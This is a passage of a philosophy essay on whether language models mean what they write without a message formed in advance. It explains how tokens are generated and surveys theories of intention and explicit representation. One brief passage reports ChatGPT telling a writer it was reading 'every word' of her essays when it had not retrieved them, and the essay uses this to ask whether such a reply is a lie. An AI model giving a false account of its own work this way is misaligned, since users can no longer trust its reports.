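# Can a Language Model Mean What It Says Without a Message Stored in Advance?

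## The question and the argument behind it

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting which short piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on them. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a program means anything by what it writes, and one reason for doubt is how it produces text. A person answering a question seems to have something to say first and then find the words. A language model receives no finished message to put into words, and its program has no separate stage for composing one.

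Suppose a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain, and Claude answers, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) take this example from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever and use it to distinguish two questions. The first is whether the sentence has its ordinary meaning when Claude produces it. The second, which they call more difficult and set aside, is whether Claude itself means by it that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

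### How a model produces the sentence

The program first splits the user's question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It usually keeps common words whole, but it splits rarer ones, and in places where a linguist would not. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The program then converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training has adjusted these vectors so that tokens with related uses have similar ones.

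The vectors, with information about word order added, pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes the vector at every position in the text. The numbers these layers compute are the model's activations. If a model has anything like a message before it writes, the activations are the place to look for it.

A mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position use results from earlier positions. Stone and Stojnić liken it to a key-value store, a table in which a program looks up entries by their labels. Each earlier position has a key and a value, and the better its key matches what the current position is looking up, the more of its value the mechanism adds to the current vector. The vector at "Spain" can therefore include the information that the question is about a capital. The program normally saves the keys and values, so at the fifth word of an answer it can still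 use what it computed at the question mark. The text and the network together determine everything in this store, and the program could recompute it all from the text so far. But the store holds the results of processing the words as well as a trace of the words themselves, so it could in principle carry a half-formed answer forward without that answer appearing in the text.

At the end of the question, the last layer's vector yields a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

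P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T)

Here s(w) is the score of token w, the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose "Madrid" scores 5 and "The" scores 4. At a temperature of 1, "Madrid" is about 2.7 times as likely as "The"; at 0.5 it is about 7.4 times as likely. The lower the temperature, the more likely the highest-scoring token becomes.

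The program then picks a token, usually by a random draw that follows these probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example in which a model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". The rule for picking affects the resulting text. In slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, "The city of Paris is" continues with "the capital of France" when the program always takes the most likely token, and with "accordion Tuesday gravel" when it draws from the whole vocabulary.

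The program adds each token it draws to the text, then runs the computation again for the next one. After "Madrid", it computes new probabilities and draws "is", then "the", and so on until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. No step in this loop is specifically for deciding what the whole answer will be.

Older text-producing software was different in this respect. A railway sign turns a record of a train's time and platform into a sentence, and a weather program does the same with the results of a simulation. Stone and Stojnić point out that the text in such systems gets its meaning from a design that engineers can inspect, with data to report and rules for reporting them. Chatbots generally have no such data to report, and no designer decided that the answer about Spain should mention Madrid.

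The designers did decide how to train the network. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its computations, to make the correct token more likely. Jurafsky and Martin explain that pretraining alone is enough to make the model follow questions with answers, because the training text contains so many questions followed by answers. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and after that on preferences. In the common version of preference training, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a numerical score, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. A further stage rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as math problems. None of these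 stages rewards the model for having a message before it starts writing. Training leaves open what the network does internally to produce likely tokens, preferred responses and right answers, and preparing later tokens can sometimes help it predict the next one.

### Two senses of "intentional"

Asking whether the Madrid answer is intentional can mean two things, because "intentional" has a technical sense in philosophy as well as an everyday one.

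In the technical sense, intentionality is the power of a mental state to be about something, or to represent it. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the term goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the picture behind it is of the mind as a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. A belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain has intentionality, and so does a fear of Madrid's traffic, or even a thought about El Dorado, which does not exist. An intention to visit Madrid is also about Madrid, but intentions are only one of many kinds of state with intentionality. Words can have it too, at least when a speaker uses them to convey what she thinks.

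The everyday sense concerns purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. A tour guide may intend to tell her group tomorrow that Madrid is the capital of Spain. She may say it now with the intention of correcting a tourist who thinks it is Barcelona. In either case, when she says it, she does so intentionally. Philosophers of action disagree about what unites the three.

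Aboutness and purpose can each occur without the other. If the guide mumbles "Madrid is the capital of Spain" in her sleep, there is a good case that the sentence is still about Madrid, but she has not said it on purpose. A person who drums her fingers on a table to pass the time does so on purpose, but the drumming is not about anything.

The argument from the missing message assumes nothing about consciousness. In the sense most philosophers have in mind, a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to feel pain. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel observes that philosophers of mind have often treated consciousness and intentionality as independent of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) contrasts "separatist" views, which separate the two, with "intentionalist" views, which connect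 them in some way. A philosopher who thinks that only a conscious being's states are really about anything, and that language models are not conscious, could dismiss the Madrid answer without asking what the model had stored before it wrote.

### The argument from the missing message

Set out in full, it has three premises:

1. An output is intentional only if an intention with that content produced it.
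2. Such an intention is an explicit representation of the message, in place before the output begins.
3. A language model has no such representation.

So a language model's outputs are not intentional.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that Claude's answer is intentional has to reject at least one of its three premises. Assessing the three requires quite different kinds of evidence.

Applied to the example, premise 1 requires that something in Claude amounted to an intention to say that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that this intention caused the words. It is not enough that the sentence is true, or that the fact affected the network during training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, allow a model at most an intention to predict a token, which would not satisfy the premise because it is not an intention to say anything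 about Spain.

How plausible premise 1 is depends on what "intentional" means. If it means that Claude said the sentence on purpose, the premise is close to a truism, though it can be disputed. If it means that the sentence is about Madrid, the premise is a substantial claim about language, because the conventions of English might make the sentence about Madrid no matter what produced it. Stone and Stojnić take roughly this view. They describe three claims that cannot all be true: that chatbot talk is meaningful, that it could be meaningful only if chatbots had communicative intentions, and that chatbots have none. They reject the second, which allows the sentence to be meaningful but leaves open whether Claude meant anything by it. Their puzzle closely resembles the argument from the missing message, but it assumes nothing about what form an intention takes or when it has to be present.

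That commitment is premise 2. It requires that, before the token "Madrid" appears, Claude has an internal state that represents the whole claim that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that the system can use this state as a unit (roughly what "explicit" means here). A state that only made "Madrid" the most likely next token would not be enough. The premise is appealing because it fits a familiar picture of human speech, found in the psychological models that Stone and Stojnić summarise, in which a speaker starts with a message not yet in words and then chooses the words. Premise 2 makes this a requirement for anything that could speak intentionally. But people may not always speak that way, and even if they do, it may not follow that every speaker must.

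The railway sign meets the requirement in premise 2, because a record of the train's time and platform is stored before the sentence appears. Yet hardly anyone would say the sign has intentions of its own. A stored message is therefore not sufficient for an intention, and the premise is defensible only as a claim that one is necessary.

Premise 3 is about the machine, and a well-known informal version comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun said of people that "we plan our answer before we produce it", and that language models put out one token after another without planning the answer. LeCun's evidence was the generation loop itself. Millière and Buckner would call this an instance of the "Redescription Fallacy", which is to conclude that a system can't have some mental capacity because its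 operations can be described in simple, unflattering terms. For example, a piano is a set of hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony. Supporting premise 3 would take evidence that a system of this kind cannot form a message in advance, or that actual models do not.

The Madrid example shows how little can be inferred from the token-by-token loop. Before the program draws its first token, the network has already processed the entire question, and the resulting activations favour "Madrid" over "Barcelona". Whether they also contain the rest of the claim depends on the trained network, and can't be inferred from the fact that tokens come out one at a time. The random draw also matters less than one might expect. If it had produced "The" instead of "Madrid", the answer might have been "The capital of Spain is Madrid", a different sentence with the same message. LeCun made a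 similar point about bilingual speakers, whose planned answer is much the same in French or English. It would be more damaging if an unlucky first word regularly led the model to answer "Barcelona", because then any message it had stored would not be controlling what it wrote.

Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If that reasoning includes the words "the capital is Madrid", a representation of the message exists before the answer begins, and the model can draw on it. For those answers, premise 3 looks false, or at least needs rewording. But the model also wrote the reasoning one token at a time, so the same question arises about the first words of the reasoning.

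Whether a model can lie depends on the answer, since lying, on the usual account, means deliberately saying something you believe to be false. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading the essays she had sent. It replied that it was reading "every word", but it had not retrieved them. The reply was false if the sentence had its ordinary meaning, but it was a lie only if ChatGPT also said it on purpose while internally representing it as false.

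## What it takes to say something intentionally

According to premise 2 of the argument from the missing message, an intention to say something is an explicit representation of the message that exists before the output begins. This combines a claim about timing, that the intention comes before the act, with a claim about content, that the intention contains everything the speaker goes on to say. One claim can be true without the other. Philosophers developed several detailed accounts of intention in the twentieth century, mostly with people in mind, and premise 2 should fit at least some of them. The main example will be the tour guide who tells a tourist that Madrid, not Barcelona, is the capital of Spain.

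### Meaning something by an utterance

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) began by distinguishing two uses of the word "mean". Spots on the skin can mean measles, but if the patient does not have measles, the spots did not mean that. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has miscounted. The meaning of the rings is related to what a person meant by them, and Grice wanted to know what it takes for a person to mean something.

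Grice found the conditions by testing cases. Suppose a man leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect its owner. The man intends to produce a belief, but he has not told the detective anything. So a speaker must also intend the audience to recognise what she is trying to do. That is still not enough, as another case shows. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he intends this. But he has shown her that John is dead rather than told her, and the head would have convinced her whatever she thought he intended.

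Grice's last pair of cases supplies what is missing. A man shows Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being too familiar with Mrs. X. The photograph would arouse suspicion even if Mr. X had come across it by accident. If the man draws the scene instead, the drawing has that effect only if Mr. X takes it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle. Grice counted the drawing as a case of meaning something, and the photograph not. The teaching handout *Grice on Meaning* numbers the three intentions that result. For the tour guide, they are:

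1. She intends the tourist to believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain.
2. She intends him to recognise that she intends this.
3. She intends him to come to believe it by means of that recognition.

The intended effect must also be something the audience can have a reason for. Grice imagined a person who blushes whenever he recognises that someone's special grunt is meant to make him blush. Grice thought the grunt doesn't mean anything, because recognising the intention causes the blush without giving the man a reason for it. The tourist, by contrast, has a reason to believe the guide and could refuse to.

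Grice gives premise 2 some support on the question of content. The first intention contains the message, since what the guide means is what she intends the tourist to believe. Her further aims, such as getting him to change his train ticket, are not part of the message.

By contrast, none of Grice's three clauses mentions a moment before the utterance, and he expressly denied that he was filling conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He thought explicit plans for what to say were comparatively rare. He also thought that a plan doesn't settle what someone meant, because a speaker who has announced that she'll use a familiar expression in a new way may slip back into the old use. We usually assume that people intend what others normally convey by the same words, and we use the context to settle doubts. When a man shouts for a "pump" at a fire, for example, we assume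 he doesn't want a bicycle pump. We can also ask the speaker afterwards. Grice noticed that a philosopher explaining an unclear passage of his own may be deciding how to take it, not remembering what he had in mind. He regarded this as a very special case, but it suggests that a speaker's intention need not have been complete when she spoke.

To satisfy Grice's conditions, a language model would need intentions about what its user will believe and why. A state that represented only the claim that Madrid is the capital of Spain could satisfy premise 2, but it would not be a communicative intention because it would not represent an audience.

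### Acting for a reason

Grice used the word "intention" freely and said he did not hope to solve the puzzles about it. Anscombe (1957) took up those puzzles the same year in *Intention*. She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense of asking for a reason for acting. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, contrasts asking why the lights went out (a fuse blew) with asking why a man left a lecture (he needed more coffee).

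The question doesn't apply if the person can truthfully reply "I didn't know I was doing that". It still applies if she replies "For no particular reason", so people can act intentionally without having a reason to give. Anscombe also held that people know their own intentional actions without observation. The guide doesn't find out what she is saying by listening to herself. Anscombe compared a man who shops from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the mistake is in what the shopper did, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A speaker's knowledge of what she is saying is supposed to be like the shopper's list.

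Anscombe argued at length against anything like a message stored in advance, though that comparison may suggest otherwise. She denied that we mention any "extra feature" present when a person acts by calling the action intentional, and she thought it wrong to locate the real intention in some inner event that sets the body moving. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down, thereby pumps water, thereby fills a house's supply, and thereby poisons the people inside. He performs one action with several descriptions, and each later description answers the question "Why?" about an earlier one. Likewise, the guide moves her lips, says that Madrid is the capital, and corrects the tourist in a single action. Anscombe's series records an order among the descriptions, not thoughts that anyone had beforehand.

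If Anscombe is right, premise 2 is false about both timing and content, but her account has well-known difficulties. Speaks describes a person trying to make ten carbon copies at once. He makes them intentionally, but has to check the bottom sheet to know that he has succeeded. A person can also deceive herself about why she acts. And someone who falls over from dizziness may know without observation that she is falling and why, though she isn't falling on purpose. Speaks concludes that Anscombe's criteria don't distinguish intentional actions from other events, although it may still be true that anyone who acts intentionally is doing *something* she believes she is doing.

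Her argument against the extra feature is also narrower than it looks. Speaks reads it as directed at features that belong to the agent alone, apart from the surroundings. It has less force against the view, now held by many philosophers, that a brain state counts as an intention because of its relations to other states and to things outside. Anyone who hopes to find intentions in a model's activations has reason to adopt this view too, because a pattern of numbers is an intention to say something about Madrid only if it has the right relations to the question, the rest of the network and the words that follow.

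To meet Anscombe's own conditions, a model would need a reason for writing its answer and a way of knowing what it was writing without having to read it. Chatbots readily explain their answers when asked, but if a model works out its explanation from the transcript, as any other reader could, the explanation resembles the detective's record.

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, agreed that acting intentionally is acting for a reason, and argued in a 1963 essay that the reason is also a cause of the action. A reason, in his sense, combines a desire or other favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. An action is intentional, under a given description, if such a pair caused it in the right way. The study guide *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* uses the example of a man who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar he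 doesn't know about. He turns on the light intentionally but does not alert the burglar intentionally, because only the first description figures in what he wants and believes.

Davidson held that reasons are causes. Suppose a guide wants both to correct a tourist and to show off, but speaks only to correct him. Davidson thought the difference between the two motives had to be that only the first caused her remark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over this view, in which other philosophers hold that reasons explain an action by making it intelligible.

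Davidson's account comes closest to premise 2 on timing, since a cause must be present by the time its effect begins. But the guide may have wanted for twenty years to help visitors get their facts right, and only the tourist's mistake was new. As for content, she must believe something about what she is doing, such as that it will correct the tourist's mistake, but this belief need not contain her sentence. The same desire and belief might have led her to say "No, Madrid" instead.

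Davidson also saw that a cause with the right content is not enough to make an action intentional. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he did not do it on purpose. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out how a desire and belief must cause an action for it to be intentional. To say something intentionally, a model would need states that function as a desire and a belief and that cause its words in the right way. An experiment that found a representation of Madrid and showed that it caused the word "Madrid" would establish only part of this.

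### Before the act and during it

The distinction most relevant to premise 2 is John Searle's, between prior intentions and intentions in action. A prior intention is an intention to do something later, while an intention in action is present in the act itself. A man who suddenly hits someone may truthfully say that he formed no intention to do it beforehand, yet he did it on purpose. Proust (2012), in *Action*, considers it an important idea in Searle's theory that acts without a prior intention are still intentional and share part of their structure with planned acts.

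McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, discusses a pedestrian who is waiting at a red light and intends to cross when it changes. According to Searle, once she notices the change, her prior intention starts to cause intentions in action, each aimed at a limb movement. The action consists of these intentions in action and the movements they cause. An intention in action may therefore begin slightly before the movement it causes, but it is part of the action, and its content is only the movement.

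The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy objected that someone halfway across a street still intends to reach the other side. Searle accepted the point and allowed that a shrinking remainder of the original intention persists as she walks. McDowell proposes a simpler account, in which she has one intention, to cross the street. It exists before the action if she planned it and from the start of the action if she didn't, and it lasts until she has crossed. Only the amount left to do changes. At any moment, the intention is to do whatever is still needed to finish, which for someone baking a cake who has beaten the eggs includes folding in the flour. To have such an intention, a person must keep track of how far she has got.

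McDowell's account fits speech well. Halfway through "Madrid is the capital of Spain," the guide intends to finish her sentence, and she could have formed that intention as she opened her mouth. A language model that has written "Madrid is the" has a record of its progress in the text. To satisfy McDowell's account, it would also need a state that represents where the answer is going and guides the choice of words until it gets there. That state could form with the first word or a little after it, which would be too late under Premise 2.

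In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman focused mainly on intentions for the future. He argued that, unlike desires, they are commitments. A guide can want to talk about Madrid on Tuesday and also want to talk about Toledo. Once she intends to talk about Madrid, she has settled the matter. She stops weighing the alternatives unless something new comes up, rules out options that would conflict with the talk, and starts thinking about what she needs to do to give it.

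An intention of this sort exists before the act by definition, but Bratman insisted that plans are typically partial. The guide's plan to talk about Madrid leaves her sentences open, and she fills them in later. Bratman considered this an advantage of planning, because people have limited time to think and cannot foresee everything. So the intentions that best meet premise 2's requirement on timing usually don't meet its requirement on content. To have such an intention, a model would need a state that lasts over many tokens, excludes some continuations otherwise open to it, and resists change unless there is a reason for it. The state would also have to commit the model to something it had not yet written, because a model that merely stays consistent with its earlier words could be relying on those words alone.

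Bratman also gave a reason to doubt premise 1, that an output is intentional only if an intention with that content produced it. In his example, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but he thinks trying for both gives him the best chance of hitting one. He hits the first target, and he does so intentionally. But if he intended to hit it, he equally intended to hit the second, since he was treating the two alike, and he would then have intended two things he knew he could not both do. Bratman concluded that he had neither intention. If Bratman is right, a person can do something intentionally without intending to do exactly that, provided that she has a suitable related intention. Not everyone accepts this description of the case, but premise 1 would be safer if it required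 only some suitable intention.

### Ryle's regress

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that an act is intelligent because of an act of thinking that comes before it. He first gave the argument in a lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945), and then at greater length in a book, *The Concept of Mind*. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considered, intelligently, how to do it. Considering how to do something is also an act that can be done well or badly, so the agent must first have considered, intelligently, how to consider it, and so on without end. No intelligent act could ever begin. In the lecture, Ryle compared this position to a world in which nobody has any money, so nobody can borrow any.

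His examples show where the regress starts. If a hero had to recall a suitable moral principle before diving in after a drowning man, he would already need good sense to think of that principle rather than a recipe. He would also need good sense to apply it. A poor chess player might learn every tactical maxim that a strong player can teach him, recite them all on demand, and still play badly because he does not see which one fits the position. Another maxim about when to use the others would leave him with the same problem.

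Ryle's subject was intelligence, but he treated purpose in the same way. He argued that a clown who trips on purpose does one thing, rather than first forming a purpose and then tripping. Of people who had to plan every thought, he wrote that "this planning would itself be unplanned". The same regress refutes the view that saying something intentionally requires first intentionally composing it, because composing a message would then require first composing a message about what to compose.

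The argument allows that people sometimes plan what they say. Ryle accepted that we often think before we act, and sometimes in order to act properly. The argument also allows for some prior states, because a state is not something a person does and so needs no earlier act to make it intelligent. If the message "Madrid is the capital of Spain" simply comes to the guide's mind, through processes that she doesn't carry out on purpose, no regress begins. Premise 2 requires only a representation of the message, so the regress does not refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* cautions against using the regress against inner states of grasping a proposition, though it adds that bringing such states into the dispute begs the question against Ryle. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought that the mind follows internal instructions, replied to Ryle that the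 regress stops at operations simple enough for the nervous system to perform without instructions.

But if an unplanned process can produce the message that then produces the words, it isn't obvious why such a process could not produce the words directly, with the intention forming as they come out. A defender of premise 2 needs an independent reason to require a message in between.

Ryle suggested that a performance is intelligent because of how it is carried out, not because of what came before it. Someone who acts intelligently is ready to notice and correct mistakes, and to learn from what works. A parrot can make the same witty remark as a humorist, but it can't make another one to suit a different conversation. If Ryle is right, we should judge whether a speaker or a model says something intentionally by how it behaves across many situations, as those who treat intentions as patterns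 in behaviour also do.

### Three ways of speaking

Suppose the tourist remarks that Barcelona must be a noisy capital, and the guide says "Madrid's the capital" without thinking about it first. She says it intentionally. If he asks why she said it, she can answer that he was wrong, and she intends him to take her word for it. But she had no prior intention to say it and no plan that included it.

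She did, however, already believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and her remark had the same content as that belief. The belief was not a message, because she held it the day before and said nothing. A language model's weights likewise store the information that Madrid is the capital whether or not anyone asks about Spain. Finding that information there, or even finding it active in response to a question, is not the same as finding an intention to say it.

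A defender of premise 2 can reply that a message must have formed in an instant, just before the guide spoke. Ryle knew of this reply and complained that his opponents made the required thinking so swift that the thinker herself might miss it. Speakers may nonetheless form such messages, and psychologists have looked for evidence that they do. The claim needs that evidence, because the fact that the guide spoke intentionally does not establish it.

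The German writer Heinrich von Kleist described a harder case in his essay *On the Gradual Construction of Thoughts During Speech*. Petersen (2023) dates the essay to 1805 or 1806 in *Heinrich von Kleists „Über die allmähliche Verfertigung der Gedanken beim Reden“*. Kleist advises a friend who cannot work something out by thinking to start explaining it to the first acquaintance he meets. Kleist himself would sit for hours over a legal dispute or an algebra problem and get nowhere. Then he would mention it to his sister, who knew nothing of the subject. He had only an "obscure preconception" of what he was after, but once he had begun a sentence he had to find an end for it, and to his surprise he had the answer by the time he finished. He played for time by making inarticulate noises, drawing out the connecting words and adding phrases he didn't need.

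Kleist's most famous example comes from June 1789, when an official asked the French Estates-General whether they had heard the king's command to separate. The deputy Mirabeau answered that they had. Kleist was sure that Mirabeau did not yet know how his answer would end. Mirabeau repeated himself, asked what entitled the official to give them commands, then hit on the idea that the deputies represented the nation, and ended by declaring that only bayonets would make them leave. Kleist couldn't know what was in Mirabeau's mind, and a practised orator might open mildly on purpose. Kleist's report of his own experience is better evidence, though it too is a recollection. Most people will recognise the experience, and since premise 2 is a claim about every intentional utterance, a single genuine case would refute it.

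Kleist's sentences seem intentional. He begins on purpose, could say why he is talking, and knows roughly what he is looking for, well enough to recognise it when it comes. By the end he means what he says, although he could not have said it at the beginning. McDowell's account covers this easily, since Kleist intends to do whatever it takes to finish the thought without knowing what that will be. Grice's conditions fit less well, because Kleist wants to enlighten himself rather than his sister. *Don't think before you speak*, a recent study of the essay, treats talking to oneself as the model case of speaking in order to think, where the only audience is the speaker. Mirabeau fits Grice better. With his last clause he certainly intended the official to believe that the deputies would not move, whatever he had intended with his first "Yes".

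A defender of premise 2 can best respond by requiring a smaller message. Mirabeau may not have had his whole speech in mind at the start, but perhaps he had each clause in mind before he uttered it. Kleist's essay doesn't refute this, but the defender must then say how small the message can be. If one word is enough, then a model that favours "Madrid" before the program draws the token already has the required message, and premise 2 no longer supports the argument. The defender needs a unit longer than a word and shorter than a speech, and the accounts of intention do not supply one.

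Even if a language model starts a sentence without knowing how it will end, it does not follow that the model speaks as Kleist did. Kleist had his obscure preconception, and he could have rejected an ending that did not answer his question. A program that chose each word only because it was likely to follow the others would also reach an ending it had not known in advance, but nothing would have guided it there.

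Premise 2 fits a prepared speech best. On Sunday the guide writes out her talk about Madrid, and on Tuesday she delivers it. Every sentence exists before she speaks, and she has a prior intention to say it. Menke (2023), in *Der „Donnerkeil“ und die „Kunstgriffe“ im Fortgang des Redens*, points out that traditional rhetoric followed this order, in which the aim of the speech comes first and directs the search for material and devices, and that Kleist reversed it.

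Still, the stored text doesn't make the talk intentional. If someone had swapped the guide's pages for a talk claiming that Barcelona is the capital, and she read out a paragraph without attending to it, she would not have meant what she said, even though the whole message was stored in advance. And when she wrote her own talk on Sunday, she may have planned some sentences before writing them down, but she probably began others without knowing how they would end.

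## What makes a representation explicit

The pages the guide wrote on Sunday plainly contain her message, because anyone who reads English can find the sentence about Madrid and understand it. Premise 2 of the argument from the missing message requires the speaker to have a comparably explicit internal representation of the whole message before the first word. A language model's activations are numbers, so to apply the premise to a model, we must first say when a pattern of numbers would count as an explicit representation.

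### Explicit, implicit and tacit

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the usual distinctions in a 1982 essay, "Styles of Mental Representation". *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes his definition of explicit representation. The system must contain a physical object, such as a formula or a string of symbols, in a place where it can affect what the system does. The object must have a meaning, and the system must have a mechanism for reading it. The railway sign's record of a train's platform meets this definition.

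Dennett used "implicit" for whatever follows logically from what a system represents explicitly. If a database contains the sentences "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "The night train goes to the capital of Spain", it implicitly represents that the night train goes to Madrid, even if no program draws that conclusion. Chandler doubts that such information can explain behaviour until the system derives it. Similarly, when a language model reads two twelve-digit numbers and a multiplication sign, the input determines the product, but the model may have to write out the working before any of its states represents the answer.

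The content of a tacit representation does not appear in the system as an object or follow from anything that does, but the system behaves in accordance with it. A pocket calculator, for example, follows the rules of arithmetic without looking up a statement of them. Dennett conceded that he had defined "tacit" only by giving examples and impressions. Any system that represents things explicitly must also have some tacit knowledge. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of the Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, explains why using the example of a chess player who looks up how knights move. Something has to apply the rule to the board without looking up another rule, or Ryle's regress begins. Many writers also use "implicit" for tacit representation, which does no harm when they are contrasting it with "explicit".

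Dennett's definition leaves open how easy the object must be to read. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh addressed this in a 1990 paper, "When Is Information Explicitly Represented?" A written word has a location and a definite meaning, it keeps that meaning when someone moves it, and anyone who knows the language can understand it at once. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) reports that Kirsh considered the last property the most important. For Kirsh, information is explicit only if a system can access it in constant time, meaning within a fixed number of steps. The numeral "5" represents the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, because the reader has to calculate the root.

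Some philosophers went further and held that easy access is enough to make a representation explicit. Steiner objects that a fact stored in a network's connection weights would then count as explicit whenever the network could easily retrieve it, even if the network was doing nothing with it. Steiner proposes instead that a system explicitly represents a content at a given time if a distinct structure occurs in it at that time and has the function of carrying that content. These structures can share neurons, as long as no two consist of exactly the same active neurons. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also looks for a position between the two camps, and treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

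Steiner's definition suits language models, where the same few thousand numbers at one position help represent many things at once. Kirsh's requirement also fits, because the network has a fixed number of layers and so must extract whatever it uses to choose the next token in a fixed number of stages. A defender of premise 2 would therefore only need to find a distinguishable pattern inside the network, not a written sentence. The pattern would have to be present before the answer, carry the message, and be readable by the network without lengthy computation.

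### The queen that came out early

Dennett's best-known example of content that a system does not explicitly represent is in his review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a chess program had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes Dennett as saying that the rival program explicitly represented many things, but nothing roughly synonymous with "I should get my queen out early".

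Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, points out that we should look at the representations a system constructs while it runs, not at its lines of code. A chess program might have a general rule to adopt, in certain circumstances, the goal of moving its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise in the opening, the running program will contain the goal of moving the queen, though no programmer wrote a line about early queen moves. Cummins sets this kind of case aside as boring, but it matters most for language models. Nobody wrote a line of code about Madrid either, so if Claude has a message about Madrid, it constructs that message while it runs.

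Cummins then describes several ways the queen could come out early without any such goal. The program might evaluate moves by its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when it finds nothing good enough. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, it will reach the queen too soon, because such moves are hard to make with minor pieces early on. Or the program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. The early queen moves then depend as much on the opponents as on the program. Finally, the program might contain an instruction to move the queen early and execute it. Cummins argues that even then the program does not believe that it should move the queen early, because it has no representation of the instruction to reason from or check against evidence. It follows the instruction much as a rubber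 band stretches when pulled.

Fodor replied to Dennett with the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He accepted that people have beliefs they have never represented. For example, most people believe there are no elephants on Jupiter, but until someone mentions it, the belief plays no part in their reasoning. Fodor's claim concerned only what he called core cases, in which a belief or desire takes part in a mental process. He also distinguished representations from the rules for handling them, which can be implicit in how a system operates. The chess program represents the position on the board, but it never consults a rule about the queen, so Fodor's theory does not predict that it represents such a rule.

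Dennett and Fodor thus agree that the program contains no representation of this content. Dennett is right that a description can predict behaviour very well without matching any state inside, but Fodor is also right that this success does not show that a state with that content caused the behaviour. In two of Cummins's versions, the cause was a preference for aggressive moves or a weakness in defending knights. Changing the rules of the game could show which. If knights could make aggressive moves in the opening, the program that prefers such moves would no longer bring its queen out early, and the description would fail to predict its play.

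Fodor's distinction between representations and rules is harder to apply to a neural network than to a chess program, which keeps the position in one part of its memory and its instructions in another. In a language model, the same weights contain the information that Madrid is the capital of Spain and carry out the processing. Steiner argues on similar grounds that general knowledge in a network's weights can influence its behaviour without ever being explicitly represented. Fodor could reply that the weights are like rules, but "Madrid is the capital of Spain" looks much more like a belief than a rule of inference. If everything that affects behaviour without explicit representation counts as a rule, it is hard to see what could refute the slogan.

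A system can also represent a decision explicitly without representing the reasons for it. One example, from a DeepMind essay, is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. If it chooses a move after searching two hundred moves deep, some variable presumably records the choice, but the program may not represent anywhere why the move is better. Likewise, Claude could have a state that stands for "Madrid" without having one that stands for any reason to say it.

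Philosophers who identify beliefs and desires with patterns in behaviour do not need such states. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) explains that on these "shallow" theories an attitude may be wholly implicit in a system's complex internal make-up. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider whether a language model could have implicit intentions, and the chess program gives an idea of what one would be like. But Frankish cautions against crediting a system with a more specific content than its behaviour warrants. A thermostat cannot tell rooms and boilers from other things, so at most it believes that something is too something. Premise 2 sets a higher standard than these theories, so a model could satisfy them and still fail it.

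### When a pattern of activations represents something

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a representation, but philosophers usually require more. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

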